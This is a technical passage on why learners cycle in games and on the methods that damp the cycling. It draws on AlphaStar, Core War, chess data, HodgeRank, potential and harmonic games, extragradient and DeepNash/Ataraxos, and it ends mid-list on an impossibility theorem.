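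Part of the remaining error comes from near-ties. If the best reply has a payoff of 16 and another option has a payoff of 15, a learner with limited precision may choose the second option and leave the cycle. When the researchers set the payoff to 1 for every best reply and 0 for everything else, which removes the near-ties, the correlation rose to almost 1 for every rule except fictitious play.

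This study followed policies over time rather than counting loops. For example, it classed a reinforcement learner as unsettled if the probabilities of its main options still had an average standard deviation above 0.01 over the last 1,000 of 5,000 steps. A loop in the table was a good predictor that learning would not converge, but the unsettled learners mostly did not follow the best-reply cycle. Their paths were typically chaotic.

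Cycles become more common as games grow. With two options per player and unrelated payoffs, one game in eight has a best-reply cycle. With 30 options, 84% of games have at least one, and 36% have cycles and no resting point. Cycles are also more common when the players' interests conflict. If each player has ten options and their payoffs have a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no cycles.

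The effect of the number of players depends on the order in which they move. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that if players take turns in a fixed order, the fraction of games in which best-reply play reaches a resting point approaches zero as games get larger. If the order is random, play reaches a resting point in almost all large games that have one. With two players, the order makes little difference because a player who moves twice in a row has nothing to change the second time.

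Preference tables are more restricted than these games, but random tables are just as cyclic. If coin flips decide all 45 comparisons among ten options, a Condorcet winner exists only 2% of the time (10/2⁹), and the whole table is acyclic about once in ten million. In practice, some options are better than others, as are some ways of playing a game, so real preferences are not random like this.

### AlphaStar's league and the spinning top

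DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in 2019 at StarCraft II, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time. An agent that trains only against its latest version can learn to beat that version while forgetting how to beat earlier ones. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar against a league that kept past agents as opponents. It also added "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. The final league had 900 agents.

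Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, give a simple model of why a league helps. Imagine rock-paper-scissors with bronze, silver and gold versions of each option. Any silver option beats any bronze one, and any gold option beats both, but within each metal the usual loop remains. A learner that only has to beat its current option can go from bronze rock to bronze paper to bronze scissors forever. If it has to beat all three at once, it must move up to silver or gold. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that in layered games of this kind, a learner that keeps enough past opponents to fill the largest layer always gets to the top. In a game with no loops, one past opponent is enough. (They call such a game "monotonic", which here just means acyclic.)

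They also proposed that real games have few loops among very weak and very strong strategies and many in between, so the space of strategies is shaped like a spinning top. Some loops are very long. Go has one with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each of which uses its first stones to encode an identification number on its own half of the board, reads the opponent's number, and then plays to win or lose according to a prearranged table. Nobody would play like this, so the practical question is how many loops there are among the strategies a learner would actually visit.

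The researchers collected roughly 1,000 programs for each of eight small games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. They varied the programs' strength mainly by changing how much they searched, and included some that tried to lose. For StarCraft, they used the results of AlphaStar's league. To measure cyclicity, they computed the equilibrium of each payoff table, removed the programs it used as one cluster, and repeated this with the remaining programs. A large cluster means that many programs of similar strength counter one another. In all nine games, the clusters were largest among programs of middling strength.

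The earliest agents in the StarCraft league look as if they were designed to lose, because later agents trained to beat them and they never trained to defend themselves. Czarnecki and colleagues say that this produces the narrow bottom of the spinning top, and that they would expect only the upper cone if they could sample weak strategies more evenly. The table can't show whether AlphaStar would have cycled without a league, since all of its agents came from one.

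The clusters describe payoff tables, but the same study also simulated a learner moving through them. The learner began with a collection of the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest program that could beat the collection on average. With small collections, it cycled in every game. With collections above a critical size that varied by game, it reached the strongest programs in almost all the experiments. In an artificial game made entirely of loops, no collection was large enough to stop the cycling. The learner did oscillate, but it could only pick from a fixed list of finished programs and always took the smallest possible improvement, whereas a neural network in training can do things that are not on the list.

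### Chess and Xiangqi players

Czarnecki's programs may not play like people. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in over a billion human games from two online chess sites. They sorted players into narrow bands by Elo rating, a score based on past results, and treated each band as a strategy. The payoff between two bands was the average result of the games between them, with each band playing both white and black. In every year from 2013 to 2020, the clusters were largest and three-way loops were most numerous at ratings of 1300 to 1700.

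This is also the range where most players are. The researchers suggest that the loops are one reason people get stuck there, because a player has to learn to deal with many different styles before moving up. That is possible, but the method could also produce some of the pattern. Where two bands had never met, the researchers used the result predicted by Elo ratings. Elo gives each player a single score, so these predicted results can't form a loop among themselves. They are probably most common at the extremes, where there are fewer players, which would make the extremes look more orderly than they are. Neighboring bands are also so evenly matched that chance can change which one appears stronger.

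Each rating band averages over thousands of people with different openings and habits, so it isn't a style of play either. The loops in this table are between groups, and the researchers did not track individual players through them. They also ran Czarnecki's simulated learner on their table, and it converged when its collection held at least 50 bands. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same bulge at middle ratings among human players of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, again from a payoff table of rating bands.

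### Populations of evolving programs

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) studies populations that evolve against each other in the standard zero-sum game of rock-paper-scissors, where each member is a mix of the three options. Ordinary competitive evolution commonly keeps such a population cycling, and the researchers tested whether a control method could steer it to the equal mix. The method worked more reliably with larger populations, which give better estimates of how well each mix is doing. These experiments track the strategies themselves, but only in rock-paper-scissors, where theory already predicts cycling.

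In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied a much richer game, Core War, in which two or more short programs share a computer's memory, each written to make the others crash. In each round, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) repeatedly rewrote programs, and a selection procedure kept the ones that did best against earlier champions. The best program became the next champion. The researchers repeated this process from 96 starting programs and varied how many past champions each new program had to compete against.

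They then looked for loops of three among the champions of a run. Using ten past opponents instead of one reduced the total number of loops by 77%. This supports the idea behind AlphaStar's league, although the result partly follows from the method. A longer history favors champions that beat all their predecessors, and if every champion did so, there could be no loops.

A loop among champions in the payoff table shows that at least one champion lost to an earlier one, so the run had lost some progress, but it doesn't show that the programs returned to an old strategy. The study measured movement more directly by comparing each champion's results against 317 human-written programs with those of the previous champion. The differences shrank over the rounds, so behavior was slowly stabilizing. Kumar and colleagues note that this is partly expected, since each new opponent matters less as the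 history grows.

At every history length, the champions also beat or tied a growing share of the human-written programs. Even the runs with the most loops, those that faced only the latest champion, kept getting better on average. The spinning-top picture would suggest this for programs that are still far from the top, where a learner can go partway around a loop and still move up.

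## What the absence of cycles guarantees

Cycles in a payoff table don't always trap a learner, as the Core War champions showed. The absence of cycles does give guarantees, but their strength depends on the learner.

If the preferences in a finite table are acyclic, at least one option is unbeaten. Otherwise one could keep stepping from each option to one that beats it and would eventually return to an earlier option, which is a cycle. Putting an unbeaten option at the top of a list, removing it from the table and repeating gives an order consistent with every comparison.

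The absence of cycles is enough to make the simplest learner stop. This learner switches to any option that beats its current one, so each switch moves it up the order, and with n options it stops after at most n − 1 switches. Learners that mix their options or face a separate opponent also respond to the size of the margins, which the order does not determine.

### A ranked part and a circular part

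Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, showed how to split any table of margins into a ranked part, given by differences between the options' scores, and a circular part, made up of flows around loops. The method is now known as HodgeRank. The ranked part of the margin of i over j is s_i − s_j, where s_i is the score of option i, and the circular part is the remainder. If all pairs have been compared equally often, s_i is the average of option i's row of margins, including the zero against itself.

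Suppose A beats B by 0.3, B beats C by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.1. A's margins are 0, 0.3 and −0.1, so its score is 0.067. B and C both score −0.033.

| | Margin | Ranked part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C over A | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

With three options, the circular part of each margin is one third of the sum of the margins around the loop, here 0.6/3 = 0.2. In general, each option's circular margins add up to zero. The scores are the least-squares fit to the margins, and the sum of the squared margins equals the sum of the squares of the two parts. Here that sum is 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14, and the circular part accounts for 86% of it.

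Real data usually lack comparisons for some pairs of options, and the scores then come from a least-squares regression. This takes much less computation than finding the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons, which is an NP-hard problem. When comparisons are missing, every triangle of compared options can be consistent while a longer loop remains, as in a six-option example from Jiang and colleagues. They therefore split the circular part further, into loops of three options and longer loops.

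They use the size of the circular part to judge how far to trust the ranking, but they don't assume the circular part is error. For example, a group of gourmets might have circular preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer any food in the second set to any in the first. The ranking is then reliable between the two sets but meaningless within each.

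### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

A table with no cycles can still have a circular part. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 0.1, the margins around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. This leaves a circular part of about 0.033 on each pair. The circular part would be zero only if A beat C by 0.2.

Preferences with no circular part are additive, meaning that every margin is a difference of scores. Strong transitivity is a weaker condition. It requires that if A beats or ties B, and B beats or ties C, then A's margin over C is at least as large as each of the other two. Additive preferences are always strongly transitive, and strongly transitive preferences are always acyclic, but neither statement works in reverse:

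| A over B | B over C | A over C | Acyclic | Strongly transitive | Additive | Circular share of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | yes | yes | yes | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | yes | no | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | yes | no | no | 39% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | no | no | no | 86% |

In the third row, A beats both B and C, but B has the highest score (0.10, against 0.05 for A) because it beats C by a wide margin. A learner given only the ranked part would settle on B, which loses to A 60% of the time. This matters for methods that clean up comparison data before training, which a later section covers.

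Whether preferences are additive also depends on the scale. The Bradley–Terry model is additive in the logarithm of the odds, not in the margin. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. That is a margin of 0.19, while adding the two margins of 0.10 gives 0.20. Data that fit the model perfectly therefore have a small circular part when measured in margins.

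### Potential games

Suppose two players each hold one option and take turns switching whenever switching makes the player better off. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described a class of games in which this switching always ends. In an exact potential game, a single function of all the players' choices, called the potential, changes by exactly the amount that the switching player gains. In an ordinal potential game, the potential rises if and only if the switching player gains, but the amounts can differ.

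The potential rises with every improving switch, so the players can never return to an earlier combination of choices. Since there are only finitely many combinations, the switching must end, and it can end only where no player gains by changing. Such a combination is a pure equilibrium, meaning that nobody randomizes. A game in which every sequence of improving switches ends has the finite improvement property.

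Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, applied the same split to games. They draw a graph of all combinations of choices, connect those that differ in one player's choice, and label each connection with what that player gains by switching. Every finite game is then the sum of three parts:

- a potential part, in which the gains are differences of a single function
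- a harmonic part, in which the gains from all possible switches at any combination add up to zero
- a nonstrategic part, which depends only on what the others do and so affects nobody's incentives

For a game built from a preference table, this gives the same answer as splitting the margins. In one of their examples, rock-paper-scissors with three unequal stakes, each stake in the harmonic part is the average of the three, just as the circular part above is the average of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A preference game is therefore an exact potential game only if its margins are additive, and the potential is then the sum of the two players' scores.

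Strong transitivity is enough for the finite improvement property. It implies that a higher-ranked option does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so each improving switch moves a player up the ranking. With n options, two players can make at most 2(n − 1) such switches. (Strong transitivity is not always welcome: a later section describes how language models can collapse under it.)

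Acyclic preferences alone do not give the finite improvement property. With the margins in the third row of the table, two players can make improving switches forever (the first player's choice comes first):

AC → BC → BA → CA → CB → AB → AC

At AC, the first player wins by 0.05, and switching to B would raise the margin to 0.4. At BA, the first player loses by 0.1, and switching to C would reduce the loss to 0.05. In the other switches, a player repeats one of these two moves or abandons C when it faces B. The game contains a loop even though the preferences do not, because an option that loses overall can still be an improvement against a particular opponent.

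The players could leave this loop at any time. At BA, for example, the first player would do even better by switching to A, and AA is an equilibrium. A game is called weakly acyclic if, from every combination, some improving path leads to a pure equilibrium. Peyton Young introduced this class in 1993. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2011) notes that in these games, players who choose at random among their improving switches are certain to reach a pure equilibrium eventually. A game can have a pure equilibrium without being weakly acyclic. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives an example with a single pure equilibrium that improving switches cannot reach from some starting points.

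Any preference game with a Condorcet winner is weakly acyclic, even if the other options form cycles. Unless both players already choose the Condorcet winner, at least one player is choosing another option and is not ahead. That player gains by switching to the Condorcet winner, and the opponent, if not already choosing it, then gains by doing the same.

### Why a Condorcet winner is enough

A Condorcet winner also stops a gradient learner from circling. In self-play with margins as payoffs, a replicator learner's average payoff is zero, so the logarithm of each option's probability changes at a rate equal to that option's payoff. If one option, chosen with probability p, beats every other by at least d, its payoff is at least d(1 − p), because it ties with itself and wins by at least d against everything else. Therefore p rises toward 1.

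This argument doesn't depend on the other options' margins against one another, so cycles among them cannot prevent convergence. Acyclic preferences without ties always have a Condorcet winner. Acyclicity is therefore sufficient for this learner to settle, but not necessary. If ties leave several options unbeaten, the learner may settle on a mixture of them.

By the same argument, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by at least a factor of e^(dt) in time t, so p takes at most 9.2/d time units to rise from 1% to 99%. That limit is about 18 units for the all-10 die, which always wins, and would be about 165 for an option that won by only 1/18.

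A learner can oscillate a lot before it settles when one option narrowly beats every option in a strong cycle. Suppose a fourth option beats rock, paper and scissors by 0.05 each and starts at 1% probability. While its probability climbs, the relative probabilities of the other three go around the cycle about four times if they start nearly equal. Someone who stopped training early could conclude that this learner cycles indefinitely.

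The result also holds in some less ideal conditions. With multiplicative weights, the winner's probability still rises at every step if the step size η is less than 2d, even though finite steps drive a learner away from a mixed equilibrium. The winner's payoff adds at least ηd(1 − p) to its log-probability, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 subtracts at most η²(1 − p)/2. With two replicator learners that start from different policies, one player's probability of choosing the winner can fall for a while. But the product of the two players' probabilities always rises, because their average payoffs are negatives of each other and cancel.

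The guarantee is weaker for the softmax gradient learner. The winner's logit always rises, but at a rate proportional to the winner's probability. If the winner is rare, a common option's logit may rise faster, in which case the winner's probability falls at first.

### Harmonic games

Harmonic games have no potential part. Candogan and colleagues conclude that, unlike potential games, they generally have no pure equilibria. At a pure equilibrium, no player can gain by switching. In a harmonic game, the gains from all possible switches add up to zero, so no player could lose by switching either. Every player would therefore have to be indifferent among all their options, which almost never happens. It is always an equilibrium for every player to choose each of their options with equal probability.

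Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, analysed how replicator learners behave in harmonic games with any number of players. Under a measure of volume that gives more weight to changes in small probabilities, a set of starting points keeps its volume during play if and only if the game is harmonic. They also found a quantity that stays constant during play in harmonic games, and proved that play in these games is Poincaré recurrent. Earlier proofs of recurrence covered little beyond two-player zero-sum games and their close relatives.

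A second paper by Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024), extends the result to the whole "follow the regularized leader" family. It also uses a broader definition of harmonic games, which allows each option its own positive weight in the sum of gains. With finite steps, the standard form of these learners can end up in a permanent cycle of best replies, but adding a look-ahead step makes them converge, as the next section explains. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) proves that even the smallest amount of noise replaces recurrence with a drift toward the boundary.

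The broader definition includes every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the options, even if the game is partly ranked. The table with margins of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 is 14% ranked, but it has such an equilibrium, with probabilities of 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C. A replicator learner therefore circles this equilibrium forever.

The ranked part gives each option a fixed bonus whatever the opponent does, so it moves the center of the orbit without damping the circling. The learner settles once the ranked part is large enough to reverse a margin and break the loop. In this example, it would have to more than double for A to beat C and become a Condorcet winner.

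A potential part can have more effect in other games, where one player's best choice may depend on cooperating with another. Legacci and colleagues mixed a potential game with a harmonic one in simulations, and recurrence broke down as the share of the potential game grew. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) reduces the split to a single number, which is zero only for harmonic games in the original, unweighted sense. As the example above shows, a learner in a preference game may not settle even when this number is positive.

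### Small circular parts

Exact potential games are rare, but *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) proves that games close to one behave similarly, in a limited sense. The distance δ between two games is the largest difference between them in what any player gains by changing their own choice. If a game is within δ of a potential game and has h combinations of choices, better-reply play ends up among combinations where no player can gain more than δh by switching.

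The changes in potential around any loop add up to zero. Each player's gain differs from the change in potential by at most δ, and a loop that doesn't repeat itself has at most h switches. The gains around the loop therefore add up to at most δh, so no single gain can exceed δh.

For preference games this bound is usually too loose to be useful. Three options give nine combinations, and δ is twice the circular part. With a circular part of 0.2, the bound is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, but no switch in a preference game can gain more than 1. With three options, the bound is informative only if the circular part is below about 0.056, and this threshold falls as the number of options grows.

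The bound also limits how much players gain by moving but not how far they move. The three circular dice have margins of only 1/18, so their game is within 1/9 of one in which all payoffs are zero. A learner in this game still circles as widely as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but more slowly.

Candogan and colleagues do have results about the policies themselves for two other learning rules:

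- **Fictitious play.** If the game has finitely many equilibria and is close enough to a potential game, the time average ends up near an equilibrium. The required closeness depends on the game.
- **Logit response.** Players usually choose the best reply but sometimes explore, with a parameter τ that sets how often. The long-run probability of each combination differs from a formula based on the potential by at most tanh(δ(h − 1)/τ). With three options, δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.5, that is 16 percentage points.

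These results require the game to be close to a potential game, and being close to some other game in which play settles is not enough. Candogan and colleagues give an example with two players and two options each, in which better-reply play always ends at the same equilibrium. If one payoff changes from slightly above zero to slightly below it, the players cycle through all four combinations forever, and a player gains as much as 2 from some of the switches.

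Preference tables can be just as fragile. Suppose A beats B by 0.3, B beats C by 0.3 and A beats C by 0.01. The preferences are acyclic, and a replicator learner settles on A. If C beats A by 0.01 instead, the equilibrium becomes 49% A, 2% B and 49% C, and the learner circles it. The circular part barely changes, from 0.197 to 0.203. Distinguishing a margin of 0.01 from zero with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 comparisons of A with C, so with less data, nobody could reliably tell which case the learner faces.

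## Monotone games and the methods that stop the rotation

Whether a preference table has a cycle can depend on a margin too small to measure, so a learner that settles with or without a cycle is useful. Such learners exist, and the usual analysis of them starts from monotone games.

Let z be the vector of all the players' parameters and F(z) the combined gradient field of their losses. A plain gradient step moves the players from z to z − ηF(z). The game is monotone if every two points z and z′ satisfy

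⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0,

where the brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add the results". It is strongly monotone if the left side is always at least μ‖z − z′‖² for some μ above zero. J. Ben Rosen used a closely related condition in 1965 to show when a game has only one equilibrium.

If the steps are tiny, the squared distance between two learning paths changes at a rate of −2 times this inner product. In a monotone game, the distance therefore never increases. In a strongly monotone game, it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt), so all paths converge to the same equilibrium.

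Rock-paper-scissors is monotone. Let A be its payoff table and p and q the two players' mixes, so that the field is (−Aq, −Ap). For two pairs of mixes that differ by Δp and Δq, the inner product is −Δp·AΔq − Δq·AΔp, which is zero because A is antisymmetric. The same holds for every game built from a preference table, with or without a cycle. Monotonicity in this sense therefore neither rules out preference cycles nor stops a gradient learner from circling.

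Strong monotonicity does make a difference. For a learner in self-play, z is its policy and F(z) is minus its options' payoffs. If a win in rock-paper-scissors pays w and a loss costs l, the inner product is (w − l)/2 times ‖z − z′‖². This sorts the three versions of the game from the section on circling:

| A win pays | A loss costs | Inner product | Type of game | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | ½‖z − z′‖² | strongly monotone | spirals inward |
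| 1 | 1 | 0 | monotone | closed orbit |
| 1 | 2 | −½‖z − z′‖² | not monotone | spirals outward |

A game without cycles also need not be monotone. The game in which two drivers choose a side of the road is an exact potential game, but gradient learning sends a pair who both lean slightly left to the left side and a pair who both lean slightly right to the right side.

### Four kinds of step in the smallest game

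The effect of each remedy is easiest to calculate in the two-number game from earlier, where one player chooses x to lower xy and the other chooses y to raise it. The equilibrium is (0, 0). Plain gradient steps, taken by both players at once, are

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx.

The new squared distance from the equilibrium is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), which is above 1 for every step size.

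Now charge each player a penalty of μ/2 times the square of its own number. This adds μz to the field and makes the game strongly monotone. The updates become

x ← (1 − ημ)x − ηy and y ← (1 − ημ)y + ηx,

and the distance changes by a factor of √((1 − ημ)² + η²). This is below 1 only if η is less than 2μ/(1 + μ²). So even in a strongly monotone game, gradient steps spiral outward if they are too large for the penalty.

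The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, has no penalty. The players take a trial step, compute the gradients at the point they reach, then go back and apply those gradients from where they started. In this game the result is

x ← (1 − η²)x − ηy and y ← (1 − η²)y + ηx.

The gradient at the trial point is rotated slightly further around the circle, so applying it from the starting point gives a step that points partly inward. The step multiplies the distance to the center by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is below 1 for any positive η below 1.

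Extragradient computes two gradients per step. The optimistic method has a similar effect but computes only one, because it reuses the gradient from the previous step. With step size η, it moves by −2η times the current gradient plus η times the previous one. This is equivalent to a step of size η along the negative of the next gradient, if the gradient changes by the same amount as it did in the last step.

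| Update | Factor per step | With η = μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | √(1 + η²) | 1.005 |
| Gradient with penalty | √((1 − ημ)² + η²) | 0.995 |
| Extragradient | √(1 − η² + η⁴) | 0.995 |
| Optimistic (in the long run) | √((1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2) | 0.995 |

The difference between 1.005 and 0.995 is small in a single step, but over about 139 steps the plain learner's distance doubles and each of the other three's roughly halves.

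### Changing the game or changing the step

With η = μ, the penalty and extragradient have exactly the same update in this game. That is only because the penalty pulls toward (0, 0), which happens to be the equilibrium. Suppose the payoff is (x − 1)(y − 1) instead, so that the equilibrium is (1, 1), and the penalty still pulls toward (0, 0). Extragradient converges to (1, 1), because the gradient there is zero and the trial step goes nowhere. The penalized learner settles somewhere else:

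- with μ = 0.1, at about (1.09, 0.89)
- with μ = 1, at (1, 0)
- with μ = 10, at about (0.11, −0.09)

Adding a penalty changes the game and moves its equilibrium closer to the anchor. Extragradient and optimistic updates leave the game unchanged and change only how each step is computed.

In rock-paper-scissors, an anchor at the equal mix causes no such bias. If a replicator learner is penalized by μ times its KL divergence from the equal mix, the eigenvalues there change from ±i/√3 to −μ ± i/√3. At μ = 0.1, each cycle near the equal mix is about a third as wide as the one before. But choosing this anchor requires already knowing the equilibrium.

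Extragradient doesn't need that knowledge. Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024) note in *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that extragradient is guaranteed to converge in monotone games, while plain gradient descent is not. A similar look-ahead step makes learners converge in the harmonic games of the previous section.

A penalty has an advantage when the game changes over time. *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2025) studies matching pennies with payoffs that vary so that each player's equilibrium probability swings by 2.5 percentage points in either direction. The game is zero-sum at every moment, so it is always monotone. If the payoffs repeat in exactly the time the learners take to complete one lap, each lap moves the players about 11 percentage points farther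 out, until their probabilities reach the limits of 0 and 1. The time average doesn't settle either. At other speeds the paths are complicated but stay within bounds, and the average converges.

The equations are those of a frictionless pendulum pushed in time with its swing. Adding a penalty acts like friction and keeps the distance bounded.

### Moving the anchor

One way to remove a penalty's bias is to let the learner settle, make the point where it settled the new anchor, and repeat. In the xy game, each round multiplies the distance between the anchor and the true equilibrium by μ/√(1 + μ²), which is about 0.1 for μ = 0.1. A weaker penalty shrinks this distance more per round, but the learner takes longer to settle.

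DeepMind used this idea in DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a good player has to be unpredictable, so the equilibrium is a mixture of the kind that learners circle. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call their method regularized Nash dynamics. It repeats three steps:

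1. Change the rewards. Whenever a player chooses an action, subtract μ times the logarithm of the ratio between the action's current probability and its probability under the anchor. Add the same amount to the opponent's reward, so that the game stays zero-sum.
2. Run the replicator equation on the changed game until it settles. A KL divergence from the settling point falls throughout, which guarantees that the learner gets there.
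3. Make the settling point the new anchor.

They illustrate this with matching pennies, using a penalty of 0.2 and an anchor at which both players choose heads 99.9% of the time. After one round, one player chooses heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. In the real game's equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. Repeating the calculation gives about 47% and 39% after the second round, and 48% and 50% after the third.

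The full system, DeepNash, replaces the exact calculation with a neural network. It changes anchors after a fixed number of training steps, even if the policy has not fully settled, and blends each anchor gradually into the next. The network occasionally made obvious mistakes because a softmax policy gives every action some probability. DeepMind therefore added a stage that removes very unlikely actions. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's all-time ranking. The win rate is only indirect evidence that the rotation stopped, because it measures how well the final policy plays, not how much the policy moved during training.

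Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a simpler method, magnetic mirror descent, in which the "magnet" is the anchor. For a table of options, its update is

new logit = (old logit + η × payoff + ημ × anchor's logit) / (1 + ημ).

With μ = 0, this update is multiplicative weights. Otherwise it takes the same step, then moves every logit part of the way toward the anchor's. Let L be the largest absolute payoff in the table. If η is at most μ/L², the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, and its KL divergence from that equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ημ at every step.

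This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The multiplicative-weights learner in the table from the section on circling used η = 1, and near the equal mix its distance from that mix grows by a factor of 1.155 per step. With the equal mix as anchor, μ = 0.2 is enough to lower this factor to 0.96, although the guarantee would require μ = 1.

The guarantee covers only a fixed anchor and a fixed penalty. To reach the equilibrium of the original game, the researchers tried two variants, one with an anchor that trails behind the current policy and one with a penalty and step size that shrink over time. They tested these in four small games, including two simplified forms of poker, and measured exploitability, which is how much a policy loses to an opponent that plays the best reply. The last iterate of each variant became steadily less exploitable. The variants did about as well as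 or better than counterfactual regret minimization, the standard method for such games, though an improved version of that method did better still. There is no proof that either variant always converges.

They also trained neural networks on two larger games, versions of 3×3 Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Magnetic mirror descent was less exploitable after 10 million training steps than after 1 million, while PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, did not reliably improve. This comparison somewhat favors magnetic mirror descent because the researchers tuned its penalty and step size but ran PPO with default settings.

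### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two newer game-playing systems give a mixed picture of how much anchoring matters.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, which overtook DeepNash at Stratego. Its training starts with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduces both. The researchers explain that keeping the penalty strength and update size in proportion damps learning that would otherwise cycle, diverge or become chaotic.

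The xy game shows why the penalty and the step size have to shrink together. Lowering μ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the bias from about 10% to 1% of the distance to the anchor, but it also lowers the largest step size that still converges from about 0.2 to 0.02. If the step size stayed at 0.1 after this change, the learner would spiral outward again.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws, and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. The same techniques produced the strongest programs yet for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best existing programs for *dou dizhu*, in which one player faces a team of two. Besides damping the cycles, Ataraxos has a network that guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and it searches ahead before each move, which DeepNash did not do.

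Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to superhuman play without a special method for stopping rotation. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of plain policy-gradient self-play on four GPUs, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An exponential moving average of the network's parameters, which gives recent values the most weight, consistently performed better than the latest parameters.

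This result could have two explanations. The latest policy may have been circling a better one, in which case an average would lie closer to the center, or averaging may have helped by smoothing out random noise in the updates. Either way, the result shows that plain self-play can produce superhuman play in a game with hidden information.

### Testing the remedies in rock-paper-scissors

Sidahmed and Chavdarova measured the distance from equilibrium directly. They treated multi-agent learning as a variational inequality, the problem of finding a point z* at which ⟨F(z*), z − z*⟩ is at least zero for every allowed z. If each player's loss is convex in its own choices, no player can gain at z* by changing only its own choices.

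They trained pairs of agents on rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies for 60,000 episodes of 25 rounds each, and averaged their main results over ten random seeds. Each agent had a policy network and a value network, trained with one of two standard algorithms, MADDPG or MATD3. The researchers replaced only the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates.

Their main remedy, lookahead, saves a snapshot of all the networks, trains normally for a while, and then moves every parameter halfway back toward the snapshot. The version they compared with other methods in rock-paper-scissors did this at three levels, every 20, 400 and 4,000 episodes.

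With the ordinary optimizer, the agents eventually moved away from the equilibrium in both games, but with lookahead they consistently ended up close to it. In rock-paper-scissors, extragradient did only slightly better than the ordinary optimizer.

The xy game may explain why lookahead had so much more effect. With η = 0.1, 20 plain gradient steps take the players about a third of the way around the circle. Moving halfway back to the snapshot then puts them at 57% of their original distance from the equilibrium, whereas 20 extragradient steps reduce the distance only to 91%. The benefit depends on the interval, however. After 63 steps the players have completed a lap and are near the snapshot but farther out, so moving halfway back leaves them 18% farther from the equilibrium than they started. Sidahmed and Chavdarova also recommend short intervals for the innermost level.

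The experiment also confirms that rewards can hide a failure to learn the equilibrium. In one comparison, the ordinary agents' rewards leveled off near the expected value because both agents kept choosing the same option and tying, which a better opponent could easily have exploited. The lookahead agents' rewards kept fluctuating, although their policies were close to the equal mix.

Some of the instability had other causes. The agents learned from a stored record of past play. When the record had room for only a million rounds, their behavior changed after about 40,000 episodes, when it filled up. Lowering the learning rate during training reduced noise in the results within a run but increased the spread between seeds for every method except lookahead.

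Results in a more complex game are less clear. In this game of deception, an adversary should win half the time at equilibrium. The adversary won 45% of the time with the ordinary optimizer, 53% with lookahead and 56% with extragradient. The standard deviations were between 11 and 27 percentage points, so these figures don't show that any method came closer to equilibrium than the others.

### What no learning rule can guarantee

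None of this adds up to a method that works in every game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that for some games, no learning rule can have all of these properties:

- The players' next position depends only on their current one, continuously and without randomness.
- Players who are at a Nash equilibrium stay there.
- There is a continuous measure of progress that falls along every path until the players reach an equilibrium, and that has a single value on each connected set of equilibria.

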